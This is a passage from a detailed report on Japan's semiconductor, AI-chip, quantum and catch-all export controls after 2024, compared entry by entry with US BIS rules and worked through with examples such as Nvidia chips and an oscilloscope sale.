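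The two rules also differ in the entry for insulation between metal lines. METI requires an aspect ratio of at least 1.8, while the US text has "1:1.8". Other US entries put depth first, as in 10:1, so a strict reader could take 1:1.8 to mean a shallow feature with a ratio of about 0.56. METI also applies a thickness range of 6 to 20 nanometres to the metal, whereas BIS applies it to the insulating film. Although the numbers are the same, exporters in the two countries could disagree about which machines the entry covers.

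### Heating, cleaning and measuring

Heating a wafer after doping activates the dopants, but too much heat makes them spread. Millisecond annealing limits the spread by heating the wafer only briefly, with lamps or lasers. Japan and the United States both control machines for 300-millimetre wafers that can heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds. The two-millisecond limit applies only to the time above that temperature.

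When a wafer dries after cleaning, the liquid's surface tension can pull down very fine structures. Supercritical carbon dioxide, a fluid under high pressure, avoids this because it leaves without forming a liquid surface. Sublimation drying avoids it by turning a solid directly into gas. Both countries control machines that clean one wafer at a time using either method. The US entry names carbon dioxide too, and neither country's entry sets a size or speed threshold.

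Defect inspection machines compare patterns on the wafer and look for faults. A machine for wafers of 300 millimetres or more needs a licence if it can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller and has one of these sources:

- light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better
- a cold field emission electron source, which doesn't need heating to release electrons
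- two or more electron-beam sources of any type

BIS uses the same list and explains that a tunable light source counts if it can produce wavelengths below 400 nanometres. Unlike the US entry, METI's has a note that includes optical parts made of caesium lithium borate, a crystal that converts laser light to other wavelengths.

Overlay metrology machines measure how well successive patterns line up. BIS wants to control them because of multipatterning, which prints one dense layer in several passes. This method lets a plant make advanced chips with older lithography machines, but only if the passes line up accurately.

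The new entries cover two kinds of overlay equipment. One is a stand-alone machine that measures a wafer's shape before exposure and uses the result to correct an EUV scanner or an immersion scanner with an aperture above 1.3. The other measures finished patterns to within 0.5 nanometres and either connects to the machine that coats and develops the wafers or can switch wavelength and take a new measurement in under 25 milliseconds. Japan and the US apply the same conditions.

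### Changes to the 2023 entries

METI also revised several entries from July 2023, mostly to cover more machines. The clearest example is the entry for anisotropic dry etching machines, which cut mainly downwards. It previously covered only machines with both a gas valve that switched in less than 300 milliseconds and a chuck, the plate that holds the wafer, with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. The valve now has to switch in less than 500 milliseconds, and the chuck needs only ten zones.

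BIS made the same change in December 2024, but it kept the faster machines with 20 zones in 3B001 and put the wider category in 3B993, while Japan covers both in one entry.

For some deposition machines with several chambers, METI dropped the condition that the machine keep the wafer in a near-vacuum or inert gas between steps. BIS had done the same, explaining that it wanted to define machines by what they could produce because transfer pressure varies between systems.

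Japan and the United States made a similar change to their controls on machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon germanium. Both removed the condition about the environment between steps and kept the requirements for a cleaning chamber and a growth temperature of 685 °C or less. Japan's METI called this a tightening, while the US agency BIS said it did not intend to change the scope of the control.

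METI loosened one entry, for machines that use plasma to deposit carbon hard masks. The entry had covered machines for films thicker than 100 nanometres with a mechanical stress below 450 megapascals. It now covers only machines for films thicker than 2 micrometres and denser than 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre, the same limits as the revised US entry.

The new entry for carbon films reverses much of this relaxation. A machine that makes 500-nanometre films with a density of 1.8 no longer meets the hard-mask entry, because its films are too thin, but it meets the new entry, which starts at a density of 1.6 and has no minimum thickness. A machine that makes films of the same thickness with a density of 1.5 meets neither entry, so it has become easier to export if the stress in its films was below the old limit.

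### Japanese and US thresholds side by side

The table compares METI's thresholds with those that BIS published in December 2024. BIS amended and clarified parts of the US rule in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The last column compares technical scope only, not destinations or the treatment of parts.

| Equipment | Japan | United States | Japan compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
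| Plasma-doping implanters | Radio-frequency and pulsed direct-current sources; n-type or p-type dopants | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Scanner upgrades | Resolution ≤ 45 nm, overlay ≤ 2.4 nm and output up by ≥ 1% | 3B993: output of a listed scanner up by > 1% | Narrower |
| Imprint lithography | Overlay ≤ 4.0 nm | 3B001: < 1.5 nm; 3B993: > 1.5 to 4.0 nm | Identical, except at exactly 1.5 nm |
| EUV pattern shaping | No numerical threshold | 3B001: same | Identical |
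| EUV masks | Made from a listed EUV blank | 3B001: same | Identical |
| Via etching | > 7 µm a minute; depth variation ≤ 2%; aspect ratio ≥ 10 | 3B001: same | Identical |
| Exposing vias | Two power and two gas sources; thickness correction; endpoint detection | 3B001: same | Identical |
| Etching insulators for DRAM | Aspect ratio > 30; opening < 40 nm | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Anisotropic dry etching (revised) | Valve < 500 ms; ≥ 10 chuck zones | 3B993: same; faster machines with ≥ 20 zones in 3B001 | Identical |
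| Tungsten deposition | Aspect ratio ≥ 3; electromagnets | 3B001: same | Identical |
| Molybdenum and ruthenium deposition | Metal source > 75 °C; pressure ≥ 4 kPa | 3B001: same | Identical |
| Insulation between metal lines | Dielectric constant < 3.0; line pitch < 24 nm; aspect ratio ≥ 1.8 | 3B001: same, but ratio written as 1:1.8 | Same numbers, different wording |
| Carbon films | Density > 1.6 g/cm³ | 3B993: same | Identical |
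| Carbon hard masks (revised) | Thickness > 2 µm; density > 1.7 g/cm³ | 3B001: same | Identical |
| DRAM capacitor insulation | At least two metal compounds; dielectric constant > 35; aspect ratio > 50 | 3B993: more than two compounds, otherwise same | Wider |
| Millisecond annealing | > 1,000 °C for < 2 ms | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Single-wafer cleaning | Supercritical carbon dioxide or sublimation drying | 3B001: same | Identical |
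| Defect inspection | Defects ≤ 21 nm, plus one listed source | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Measuring wafer shape | Corrects EUV scanners, or immersion scanners with aperture > 1.3 | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Measuring overlay | Accuracy ≤ 0.5 nm, plus track connection or switching in < 25 ms | 3B993: same | Identical |
| Implanters defined by beam current, energy or angle | Not added | 3B994 | Absent |
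| Optical metrology for three-dimensional transistors | Not added | 3B994 | Absent |

Of METI's 17 new machine specifications, 15 use essentially the same numbers as the US text. Japan's entry for scanner upgrades is narrower, and its entry for DRAM capacitor insulation is slightly wider.

The two groups that METI left out come from 3B994, another US entry for machines that support advanced production but also have other uses. The first is conventional ion implanters. BIS covers, for instance, those with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts, and those that can aim the beam to within 0.1 degrees. The second is optical instruments with software for measuring three-dimensional transistors.

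### Bulk licences

The package also removed some goods and technology from the general or special general bulk licence. Exporters of these items now have to use the narrower, customer-by-customer specific bulk licence. METI gave them until 28 November 2025, six months after the rule took effect, to switch.

Japan eased the terms for certain pressure gauges and parts of cross-flow filters bound for chip production, which companies can now export under the special general bulk licence. These items are on the control list because of their possible use in nuclear or biological weapons, but METI's advisory subcommittee thought diversion from chip plants unlikely. CISTEC notes that exporters still cannot sell them from stock and must provide a written pledge, notify METI beforehand and report afterwards.

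METI also relaxed the requirements for a specific bulk licence for mask-writing machines, masks, mask blanks, photoresists and the imprint machines in an older entry. The same package therefore made repeat sales of some imprint machines easier and added a new control on the more accurate ones. Outside chipmaking, the special general licence now covers some explosives for airbags, and it covers machine tools bound for India, Singapore, the Philippines and Malaysia if the tools have a device that detects when someone moves them.

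### Did Japan copy the US list?

Japan appears to have followed the US, since the US rule was already in force when METI published its draft and most of the numbers are the same. METI also revised its 2023 entries as BIS had just revised its own, including the new limits for carbon hard masks. CISTEC wrote at the draft stage that most of the new machine entries corresponded to US additions in 3B993 and 3B001.

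One match between the two rules came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, not from one government copying the other. Both rules added oxygen to an older entry for machines that grow compound semiconductors using a method suited to gallium oxide. Wassenaar members had agreed on the change, so Japan would have had to adopt it even if BIS had not put it into US law first.

METI may also have seen a draft of the other US entries before December. Sixty days is a short time to prepare 17 specifications with interpretive notes, especially as part of a much larger package. Japan's entry for scanner upgrades includes conditions on resolution and overlay that the published US entry lacks, so METI either wrote them itself or worked from another text. The "two or more" metal compounds in the DRAM entry could also have come from an earlier draft, but METI could equally have corrected the US wording after reading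 BIS's explanation.

The evidence for a common list is weaker than it was for the five additions of 2024. Several European governments had controlled the 2024 items before the United States did, and both the US and Japanese controls on them applied worldwide. BIS presented the December machine controls as a response to China's efforts to make advanced chips, and aimed most of them at China and other embargoed countries. EUV masks are an exception because they fall under the September rule's worldwide controls.

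METI wrote that Japan was acting under international coordination, as a responsible holder of technology, to prevent military use. That explanation would fit either a jointly prepared list or a decision to match a US one. Allies also had a practical reason to match the US rule, because it exempted some foreign-made machines from US licensing if they came from a country with equivalent controls.

Most likely, the US government chose most of the machines and METI adapted the list to Japanese law, probably after some consultation. METI left out 3B994 and wrote its own version of the upgrade entry, so it did more than translate the US rule. But apart from the EUV masks and the change agreed at Wassenaar, neither the dates nor the texts suggest that the new machine controls came from Japan.

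## Which chips, design programs and quantum parts has Japan added since 2025?

The May 2025 package also added AI chips to Japan's control list, along with computers that contain them, three kinds of chip design program, and equipment and materials for quantum computers. Japan controls chips from a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the main US test, so Nvidia's H100 needs a Japanese licence but its older A100 does not. The United States had controlled the quantum items since September 2024. METI rewrote the chip entry less than nine months after it took effect. None of its 2024 and 2025 packages includes high-bandwidth memory.

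### The chip test of May 2025

From 28 May 2025 a chip needed an export licence if it met both of the conditions that METI had set:

- a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting volatile memory
- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The exporter adds up the result for all the processors on the chip. METI's example is a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

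$$2 \times 200 \times 16 = 6{,}400$$

Multiplying by the bit length puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. A processor that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones has the same TPP for both. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest value.

The exporter takes the speed from the maker's manual or brochure. Many AI processors have a mode that skips zeros in the data, and makers often advertise the higher speed this allows, but METI counts only the speed without skipping.

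METI leaves volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, out of the transfer rate. This includes the working memory next to an AI processor, so the rate mostly measures the links between processors. Developers train large AI models on many processors at once, and slow links leave some processors waiting for data.

METI's notes name graphics processors, neural processors and chips built for a single application, among others, so relabelling a chip doesn't remove it from the list. The first version also covered analogue processors and chips that would meet the test only after reprogramming.

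The matching entry for computers covers any computer, electronic assembly or part that has at least one listed chip. A server or circuit board with a single H100 therefore needs a licence. METI also controls the technology needed to design, make or use these products.

Japan already had an entry for powerful computers, but its limit is based only on calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits. Scientists need that precision for many simulations, whereas AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A computer could therefore be very fast at AI work and still fall below the older limit.

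### The revised test of February 2026

METI published a much shorter chip entry on 14 November 2025, and it took effect on 14 February 2026. The new entry covers chips with one or more digital processors and a TPP of at least 6,000. METI called this a drafting change, but CISTEC called it a relaxation because the old entry had four categories of processor and the new one keeps only the first. Analogue processors, for example, no longer count.

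However, the new wording has no transfer-rate condition either. METI also deleted its note on how to measure the rate, so it appears to have dropped the condition. If so, the revision tightened the control on fast digital chips with slow links, and these chips matter far more commercially than analogue AI chips. CISTEC's commentary doesn't mention this.

METI changed the definition of TPP as well. It now starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. AI programs consist largely of such steps, and makers usually count each one as two operations. METI does the same:

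$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-accumulates per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

A chip reaches a TPP of 6,000 with 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 375 trillion 16-bit ones. In the first version of its explanation, METI gave the 16-bit figure as 2 × 150 trillion multiply-accumulates, then later corrected it to 2 × 187.5 trillion. The wrong figure gives a TPP of 4,800, which is the US threshold, so METI had probably adapted the American text and missed one number.

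According to CISTEC, Japan agreed the revision with allies and like-minded countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Four Nvidia chips under the Japanese and US tests

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a chip from 2020, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without zero-skipping, so the chip's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. For the fastest version of the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion with zero-skipping. The speed without it is half that, 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. An exporter who used the advertised speed would get 31,664.

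Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100 but slower links to other processors. The H20 has fast links but does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

Both designs were responses to US rules. In October 2022 BIS set a test with the same structure as Japan's first entry, including the 600 gigabytes per second, but with a performance threshold of 4,800. The H800 passed under it because of its slower links. BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition in October 2023, and the main US test now covers a chip in either of these cases:

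- Its TPP is at least 4,800.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. A second US tier covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20, with a density of about 2.9, falls just short of both thresholds.

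| Chip | TPP | Links between processors (gigabytes per second) | US test of October 2022 | US test since October 2023 | Japan from May 2025 | Japan from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
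| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

(The last column assumes that METI did remove the transfer-rate condition.)

Japan's first entry therefore had the same gap for the H800 that BIS had closed in 2023. METI's use of the older American structure in 2025 is surprising because the problem was well known by then. METI may have been working from a text that governments had drafted earlier, but its slides don't explain the choice or the threshold of 6,000.

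Before February 2026, METI defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. The A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so an exporter who read the definition very literally could have calculated 312 × 32 = 9,984 and applied for a licence. The usual figure of 4,992 counts only the inputs. METI's new definition also gives 4,992, because it uses only the numbers being multiplied.

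Japan has no density test, and it applies the threshold to each chip separately. Eight A100s in one server have a combined TPP of 39,936, but the A100 isn't a listed chip. The new computer entry therefore doesn't cover the server, though the older 64-bit entry might.

A Japanese trading company would still need permission from BIS to send A100s to China, because US controls also apply to re-exports. The higher Japanese threshold would matter most for a chip outside US jurisdiction, but few advanced AI chips are made without American software or equipment.

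Japan's control covers more destinations than the US one. Japan requires a licence for every destination, including the United States, while the US tests lead to a licence requirement only for China and a range of other countries. BIS issued a rule in January 2025 that would have extended its chip controls worldwide, but announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS also doesn't base its export decisions on the US thresholds alone. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below both tiers. In January 2026 BIS began to consider exports of some more powerful chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is within both limits but still needs a licence.

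### High-bandwidth memory is missing

AI processors need stacked high-bandwidth memory because they would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. In December 2024 BIS added stacks to its export controls if their bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. It noted that every stack then in production exceeded that limit.

Japan's packages of July 2024, May 2025 and November 2025 contain no corresponding entry. The AI chip entry doesn't cover separate memory stacks, because an ordinary stack does no calculations and has no TPP. Memory already packaged with an H100 is exported under the H100's licence. Japan does control some of the machines used to make these stacks, including the via-etching machines it added in May 2025.

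The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, so METI may have seen little need for a Japanese control, though Micron has a large memory plant in Hiroshima. This can't be the whole explanation, since METI listed the leading AI chips, which are not Japanese either. METI may also have been content to rely on US law, which BIS extended to foreign-made high-bandwidth memory through the foreign direct product rule.

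### Three kinds of design program

The 2024 package covered software for reconstructing an existing chip from microscope images, and in May 2025 METI added programs for designing new chips. None of the three entries has a numerical threshold.

**Multi-chip packaging.** Instead of making one large chip, a manufacturer can join several smaller ones in a single package. A program for designing such products needs a licence if it both supports floorplanning (deciding where each part goes) and lets engineers design or simulate the chips and the package together. Designing each part separately may not work because, for example, heat from one chip can affect its neighbours.

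METI controls design programs created or modified for chips made with **multi-patterning**. Software for this technique divides one dense layer among several masks, so that lines too close together to print at once go on different masks.

**Computational lithography** programs model the printing process, predict errors and correct the mask. Light blurs very small patterns, so the shape on the mask has to differ from the shape intended for the wafer. The new entry covers programs for deep ultraviolet lithography, including the immersion scanners discussed earlier. An older entry, agreed at Wassenaar, already covered programs for extreme ultraviolet masks.

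Like the overlay machines in the previous section, the last two programs help a plant get finer patterns from older lithography equipment.

BIS had included the same kinds of program in its December 2024 rule, so Japan was again following the United States. The largest suppliers are two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens. But the Japanese control also applies to users, so a Japanese chip designer needs a licence to send a controlled program to its engineers in China, even if it bought the program from an American company.

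### Parts and materials for quantum computers

Japan published its control on complete quantum computers before the United States did, but it controlled four groups of parts and materials for building them almost nine months after the United States.

The list now includes two types of cryogenic cooler and their parts. The first can supply at least 600 microwatts of cooling at −273.05 °C or below (0.1 degrees above absolute zero) for more than 48 hours. This entry describes the powerful dilution refrigerators that hold superconducting processors. Their cooling power limits how many cables and components engineers can put in the coldest part of the machine. The second type is the two-stage pulse tube cooler, which often does the first part of the cooling in such a refrigerator. It needs a licence if it can maintain a temperature below −269.15 °C and supply at least 1.5 watts of cooling at −268.95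 °C or below.

Parametric amplifiers strengthen the faint microwave signals that carry information out of a quantum processor. METI controls those that meet all these conditions:

- They operate below −272.15 °C, one degree above absolute zero.
- They work at frequencies above 2 and up to 15 gigahertz.
- Their noise figure is below 0.015 decibels.

The noise figure shows how much unwanted signal the amplifier adds. Engineers can convert it into a temperature, using the standard reference of 290 kelvins:

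$$\left(10^{0.015/10} - 1\right) \times 290 \approx 1 \text{ kelvin}$$

The amplifier may therefore add only about as much noise as an object one degree above absolute zero would emit. The noise from an ordinary amplifier would drown out a qubit's signal. BIS uses the same limits as Japan for the amplifiers and both types of cooler.

METI also added cryogenic wafer probers, which test devices while they are still on the wafer. Without one, engineers have to cut out a chip, mount it and cool it before they know whether it works. The US entry covers probers that can test wafers at least 100 millimetres across at 4.5 kelvin or lower.

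The fourth group is silicon and germanium with unusually low levels of certain isotopes, which are versions of an element whose atoms have different masses. About 4.7% of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus behaves like a tiny magnet and can disturb a qubit stored in an electron's spin. Japan controls silicon that contains less than 0.08% of isotopes other than silicon-28 and silicon-30. The same limit applies to germanium, where the unwanted isotope is germanium-73.

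METI wrote separate entries for wafers with a layer of the pure material, for solid silicon and germanium and their oxides, and for the fluorides, hydrides and chlorides that manufacturers can use to grow such layers. An exporter therefore can't avoid the control by shipping the gas instead of the wafer. Ordinary silicon wafers are far from the limit.

The May package's controls on metal 3D printers and high-temperature coatings also have counterparts in US controls from September 2024. METI's entries cover printers that monitor a part as they build it and automatically correct the process, as well as know-how for coating ceramic composites.

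### The other additions of November 2025

The revised chip entry was part of a package that the Cabinet approved on 11 November 2025. METI published it three days later, and most of the list changes took effect on 14 February 2026. CISTEC noted that exporters got three months to prepare instead of the usual two, probably because the shorter period would have ended around New Year. METI began accepting licence applications on 15 December.

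In its English slides, METI attributes the new controls on peptide-making machines to the Australia Group, an international regime. It added high-entropy alloy powders and modules with field-programmable logic devices to strengthen controls on advanced technology. CISTEC confirms that neither of these two additions was a Wassenaar decision and links the powders to the 2024 recommendation to act early with like-minded countries.

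A field-programmable logic device is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after buying it. It is useful for specialised work such as processing radar signals, where a custom-made chip may be too expensive. The new entry covers modules, assemblies and equipment containing such devices, if the user can still configure them and their lookup tables have at least 1.8 million inputs in total. A lookup table is a small block of memory that gives a set output for each combination of inputs, and engineers combine many of them to build a circuit. METI's example is a board with two devices, each with 150,000 tables of six inputs:

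$$2 \times 150{,}000 \times 6 = 1{,}800{,}000$$

The board exactly reaches the threshold. If the maker has locked it to one particular function, it doesn't need a licence under this entry.

CISTEC thinks METI wanted to close a loophole. Japan already controlled some of these chips, but its rules exempt many electronic items designed for use in another, unlisted product. METI wrote the new entry so that this exemption doesn't apply to the modules. METI also controls the technology for designing and making the modules, but not design programs.

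High-entropy alloys mix several metals in similar amounts, unlike steel, which is mostly iron. METI's definition requires at least five metals from a list of 15, each making up between 5% and 35% of the atoms. An equal mix of five, at 20% each, would qualify. The same entry covers powders of niobium, molybdenum, tungsten, tantalum or their alloys. These four metals withstand very high temperatures.

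These powders need a licence only if their particles are coated with an inoculant, an additive that helps crystals form as the metal solidifies and reduces defects. Inoculants are especially useful in 3D printing, where metal melts and cools quickly. METI had controlled the more advanced metal printers since May 2025, and the new entry extended its controls to these coated powders.

METI's export control subcommittee met again on 10 April 2026 to discuss the current state and future direction of the controls. The published minutes, *産業構造審議会 通商・貿易分科会 安全保障貿易管理小委員会（第 19 回） 議事要旨* (2026), record no proposal for a specific addition to the list.

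## What changed in October 2025 for goods that are not on the control list?

Since 9 October 2025, a Japanese exporter has had to apply for a licence if it learns that certain unlisted goods will be used in conventional weapons. It must also apply if the buyer works on such weapons, unless the goods are clearly for something else. Before that date, exporters to China and most other destinations had to apply on these grounds only if METI notified them. The change covers six groups of products, which include ordinary chips and some electronic test instruments but no chipmaking machines. METI can also now require a licence for unlisted goods going to Group A countries if it suspects diversion.

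### Why METI changed the rule

Japan introduced catch-all controls for conventional weapons in 2008. In its April 2024 report, METI's advisory subcommittee found that relying on notices to tell exporters they needed a licence was unfair to careful companies. Some companies didn't ask METI for advice about a deal because METI might respond with such a notice. A competitor that did ask could then have to apply for a licence that those companies had avoided.

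The subcommittee also compared Japan's rules with those of its partners, as they stood in early 2024:

| | Destinations | Must exporters act on a known weapons use? | Must they act on a known weapons user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | All outside Group A | Only for countries under a UN arms embargo | No |
| United States | China, Myanmar, Cambodia and Venezuela (49 product categories); Russia and Belarus (all goods) | Yes | Yes, with a public list |
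| European Union | Countries under certain arms embargoes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Countries under certain arms embargoes | Yes | Yes, with a list that exporters can ask about |
| South Korea | All, with different conditions | Yes | Yes, with a list that exporters can search |

Japan was therefore catching up with its partners here, and the subcommittee said so.

METI's main evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In slides from November 2025, METI wrote that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had been among the goods used to produce conventional weapons since Russia's invasion. In its April 2025 slides, METI wrote that Russia uses Japanese and other Western products as weapon parts, and cited press reports that Russia obtained some parts from Group A countries. Neither set of slides includes quantities or model numbers.

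In June 2024 METI had shown industry a list of newspaper headlines on the same problem. They were about Japanese chips reaching Russia through third countries, tank-related parts reaching Russia through China, and 63 Japanese, American and European machine tools that might have ended up in China's nuclear programme.

Most of this evidence concerns Russia, where Japan had already banned exports of many such goods. It supports a rule against diversion better than a rule about the Chinese military. For the rule about the Chinese military, the subcommittee argued more broadly that a state with its own industrial base can take fairly ordinary civilian technology, develop it at home and put it into weapons.

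The Cabinet approved the changes on 4 April 2025, and Japan promulgated them on 9 April, six months before they took effect.

### Six groups of goods

The catch-all row of the control table now has two parts. The new tests for China and similar destinations apply only to goods in the first part, which METI defines by customs code:

- machine tools, such as lathes, grinding machines and laser cutters
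- integrated circuits, including processors, memory chips and amplifiers
- radar, navigational radio and radio remote-control equipment
- drones, spacecraft, launch rockets and their parts
- navigational instruments other than compasses
- oscilloscopes, multimeters and similar electrical meters with a recording function, and analysers that use ultraviolet, visible or infrared light

Technology for designing, making or using these goods counts too.

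The chip group has no performance threshold, so it covers cheap microcontrollers as well as AI processors that fall just below the control list's thresholds. But a chip inside another product is covered only if that product has one of the chosen codes. Servers don't, so the new tests don't apply even to a server full of Nvidia A100s.

METI did not include customs heading 8486, which covers chipmaking machines, or the codes for instruments made specifically to test or inspect wafers. When an exporter asked about chipmaking and inspection equipment, METI answered that goods without one of the chosen codes need no check under the new tests. An ordinary oscilloscope in a chip plant's laboratory does need a check.

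### End use and end user

The exporter must check how the buyer will use goods in the six groups. It must apply for a licence if the contract, another document it has obtained or a message from the customer's side indicates that the goods will help to develop, make or use conventional weapons. This requirement applies even if there is a harmless explanation.

"Conventional weapons" means the goods in row 1 of the control list, and METI (2025) interprets "military" there to cover only things designed exclusively for armed forces. An army that buys an ordinary vehicle for transport isn't developing a military vehicle, but fitting it with a gun mount would count as developing one. The link to the weapon must also be fairly direct. A part for a general-purpose production machine falls outside the test, even if the machine's owner makes weapons with it.

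Even if the stated use is civilian, the exporter must check the end user. It must investigate further if the same kinds of source show that the end user develops, makes or uses conventional weapons, or has done so in the past. The same applies if the End User List places the end user under conventional weapons, a category that METI added on the day the reform took effect.

An exporter doesn't automatically need a licence to sell to a buyer of this kind. It can ship without one if the intended use and the terms of the deal make it clear that the goods are not for weapons. METI has a 20-point guideline for judging this, partly modelled on American lists of warning signs. The points include whether the customer explains what the goods are for and where it will install them, and whether it has a plausible need for them. METI's example of an implausible need is a small bakery ordering several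 high-performance lasers. Other warning signs are abnormal quantities of spare parts, unusually generous payment terms and a customer that doesn't want help with installation. If doubt remains, the exporter must apply for a licence.

An exporter can normally rely on documents it obtains in the ordinary course of business. If the End User List names the buyer as a conventional weapons concern, METI expects the exporter to check all available documents and other information, and to apply for a license unless these make it clear that the goods are for civilian use.

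According to METI, an exporter that learns its customer makes weapons meets the end-user test only if the information comes from the contract, documents the exporter obtained or the customer's side, so a press report does not count. The exporter has no general duty to collect particular documents. But if its sales staff held one that met a test, and the compliance department finds it only after shipment, the export was illegal.

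### One oscilloscope, before and after

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell an oscilloscope to a research institute in China, and the oscilloscope's performance is too low for the control list. The institute tests electronics for civilian cars, but it also has a department that designs military vehicles. It has no record of work on weapons of mass destruction and is not on the End User List.

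Before the reform, the company could ship the oscilloscope without a licence unless METI sent it a notice. This was true even if the contract said the oscilloscope was for the military vehicles.

Now the company has to work through these steps:

1. **Product.** Oscilloscopes are in one of the six groups, so the new tests apply.
2. **End use.** If the order says the instrument is for military vehicles, the company must apply. If it says the instrument is for testing civilian brake controllers, the company goes on to the end user.
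3. **End user.** A brochure that the institute sent with its order mentions the military department. METI treats a buyer as one legal entity, so the whole institute counts as a weapons developer.
4. **Other evidence.** The civilian laboratory gives its address, explains the tests and asks for normal installation and a warranty. If nothing else looks suspicious, the company can ship without a licence and should keep its records. If the institute won't say where it will use the oscilloscope, the company has to apply.

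If the military department were a separate company, the institute would not count as a weapons developer, even if that company owned shares in the institute or appointed its directors. The end-user test would also not be met if the Japanese company knew of the military work only from a newspaper.

METI says that an exporter who learns from a customer's website that the customer supplies the military does not immediately have to submit an application, and does not need to submit one at all if the civilian use is clear. METI does not say outright whether a web page counts as a document the exporter has "obtained", so a cautious company would probably treat it as one.

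### METI's new power over Group A shipments

Because of Group A's old exemption, METI could not use the catch-all controls to require a licence even if it suspected that a buyer there would send Japanese parts on to Russia. (Goods merely passing through a Group A country on their way elsewhere were a different matter, and METI confirms that the controls apply to them.)

FEFTA already had a provision aimed mainly at diversion, but according to CISTEC it had no effect because the government had never issued the cabinet order it needed. The reform supplied that order. METI can now send an exporter a notice about any goods in the catch-all row if it is concerned that they could be used for conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The exporter must then apply for a licence, which METI says it will grant only if the concern has gone away.

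Exporters don't have to assess the weapons risk of Group A shipments themselves. The subcommittee wanted METI to use its new power only as a last resort, after working more closely with the other country's export control authority.

The rules for conventional weapons now look like this:

| Destination | Before 9 October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, such as the United States | No catch-all control | METI's notice |
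| Ten countries under a UN arms embargo | METI's notice or a known weapons use, for nearly all goods | The same, plus the end-user test for nearly all goods |
| China and other destinations | METI's notice | METI's notice for nearly all goods; both tests for the six groups |

METI made it easier to sell to some friendly armed forces, which would otherwise meet the end-user test because they use weapons. Companies with a special general bulk licence can use it to supply goods from the six groups to military and security bodies in India, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. An exporter asked METI to add Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates, but METI only noted the request.

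### Chip plants and other gaps

The reform does little to restrict Chinese chipmaking because its new licensing criteria concern weapons, not technological progress. For example, they do not require a Japanese company to apply for a licence to sell unlisted test instruments to a Chinese plant that makes phone chips and has no known military customer, however advanced the chips are.

A plant that supplies chips for weapons is treated differently, because METI counts supplying weapon parts as weapons work. A company selling the plant an oscilloscope has to make sure the use is clearly civilian. But the reform doesn't affect the dry lithography scanner described earlier, even if the contract says it will make chips for artillery, because scanners are outside the six groups.

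Sales through distributors are another weak point. Many measuring instruments go to a local dealer who stocks them for later sale. METI says the end-user check is generally unnecessary if the exporter doesn't know the final customer. It recommends checking the dealer and any likely customers, but requires only an end-use check.

It isn't always clear what counts as a weapon, either. CISTEC pointed out that row 1 does not expressly mention ground-based radar or military command-and-control systems, although the Wassenaar munitions list specifically covers command-and-control software. It asked METI to adopt that list's definitions. METI replied that the text was clear enough but it would keep the difficulty in mind. An exporter dealing with an institute that develops such systems would be wise to ask METI first.

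### What exporters objected to

One company told METI that it would need at least a year to change its computer systems and reclassify its products, but METI kept to six months. Other exporters disliked the customs codes, which governments designed for tariffs. For example, the code for optical analysers includes a device that athletes use to check their health, while an infrared gas analyser has a different code that is outside the six groups.

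METI defended the analyser code by pointing to the Common High Priority Items, a list based on parts that Japan and other major countries identified in Russian weapons found in Ukraine. It added that the code alone never triggers a licence requirement. This is a reasonable answer about licences, but exporters still have to do the checking.

METI eased some of the paperwork. Companies can screen the customer first and don't need to look up the code if the sale raises no concern under either test. Manufacturers don't have to state on their classification certificates whether a product is in one of the six groups. METI refused to write a special exemption for researchers who take an oscilloscope abroad for their own use and bring it back, because it thought such trips would not normally meet the tests.

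Some commenters feared that the more complicated rules would lead to wrongful prosecutions. One cited Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers whose executives spent months in detention over alleged illegal exports before prosecutors dropped the case. METI promised to explain the rules on its website and said the effect on Japan's competitiveness would be small because its partners had similar controls. It did not directly address the risk of prosecution.

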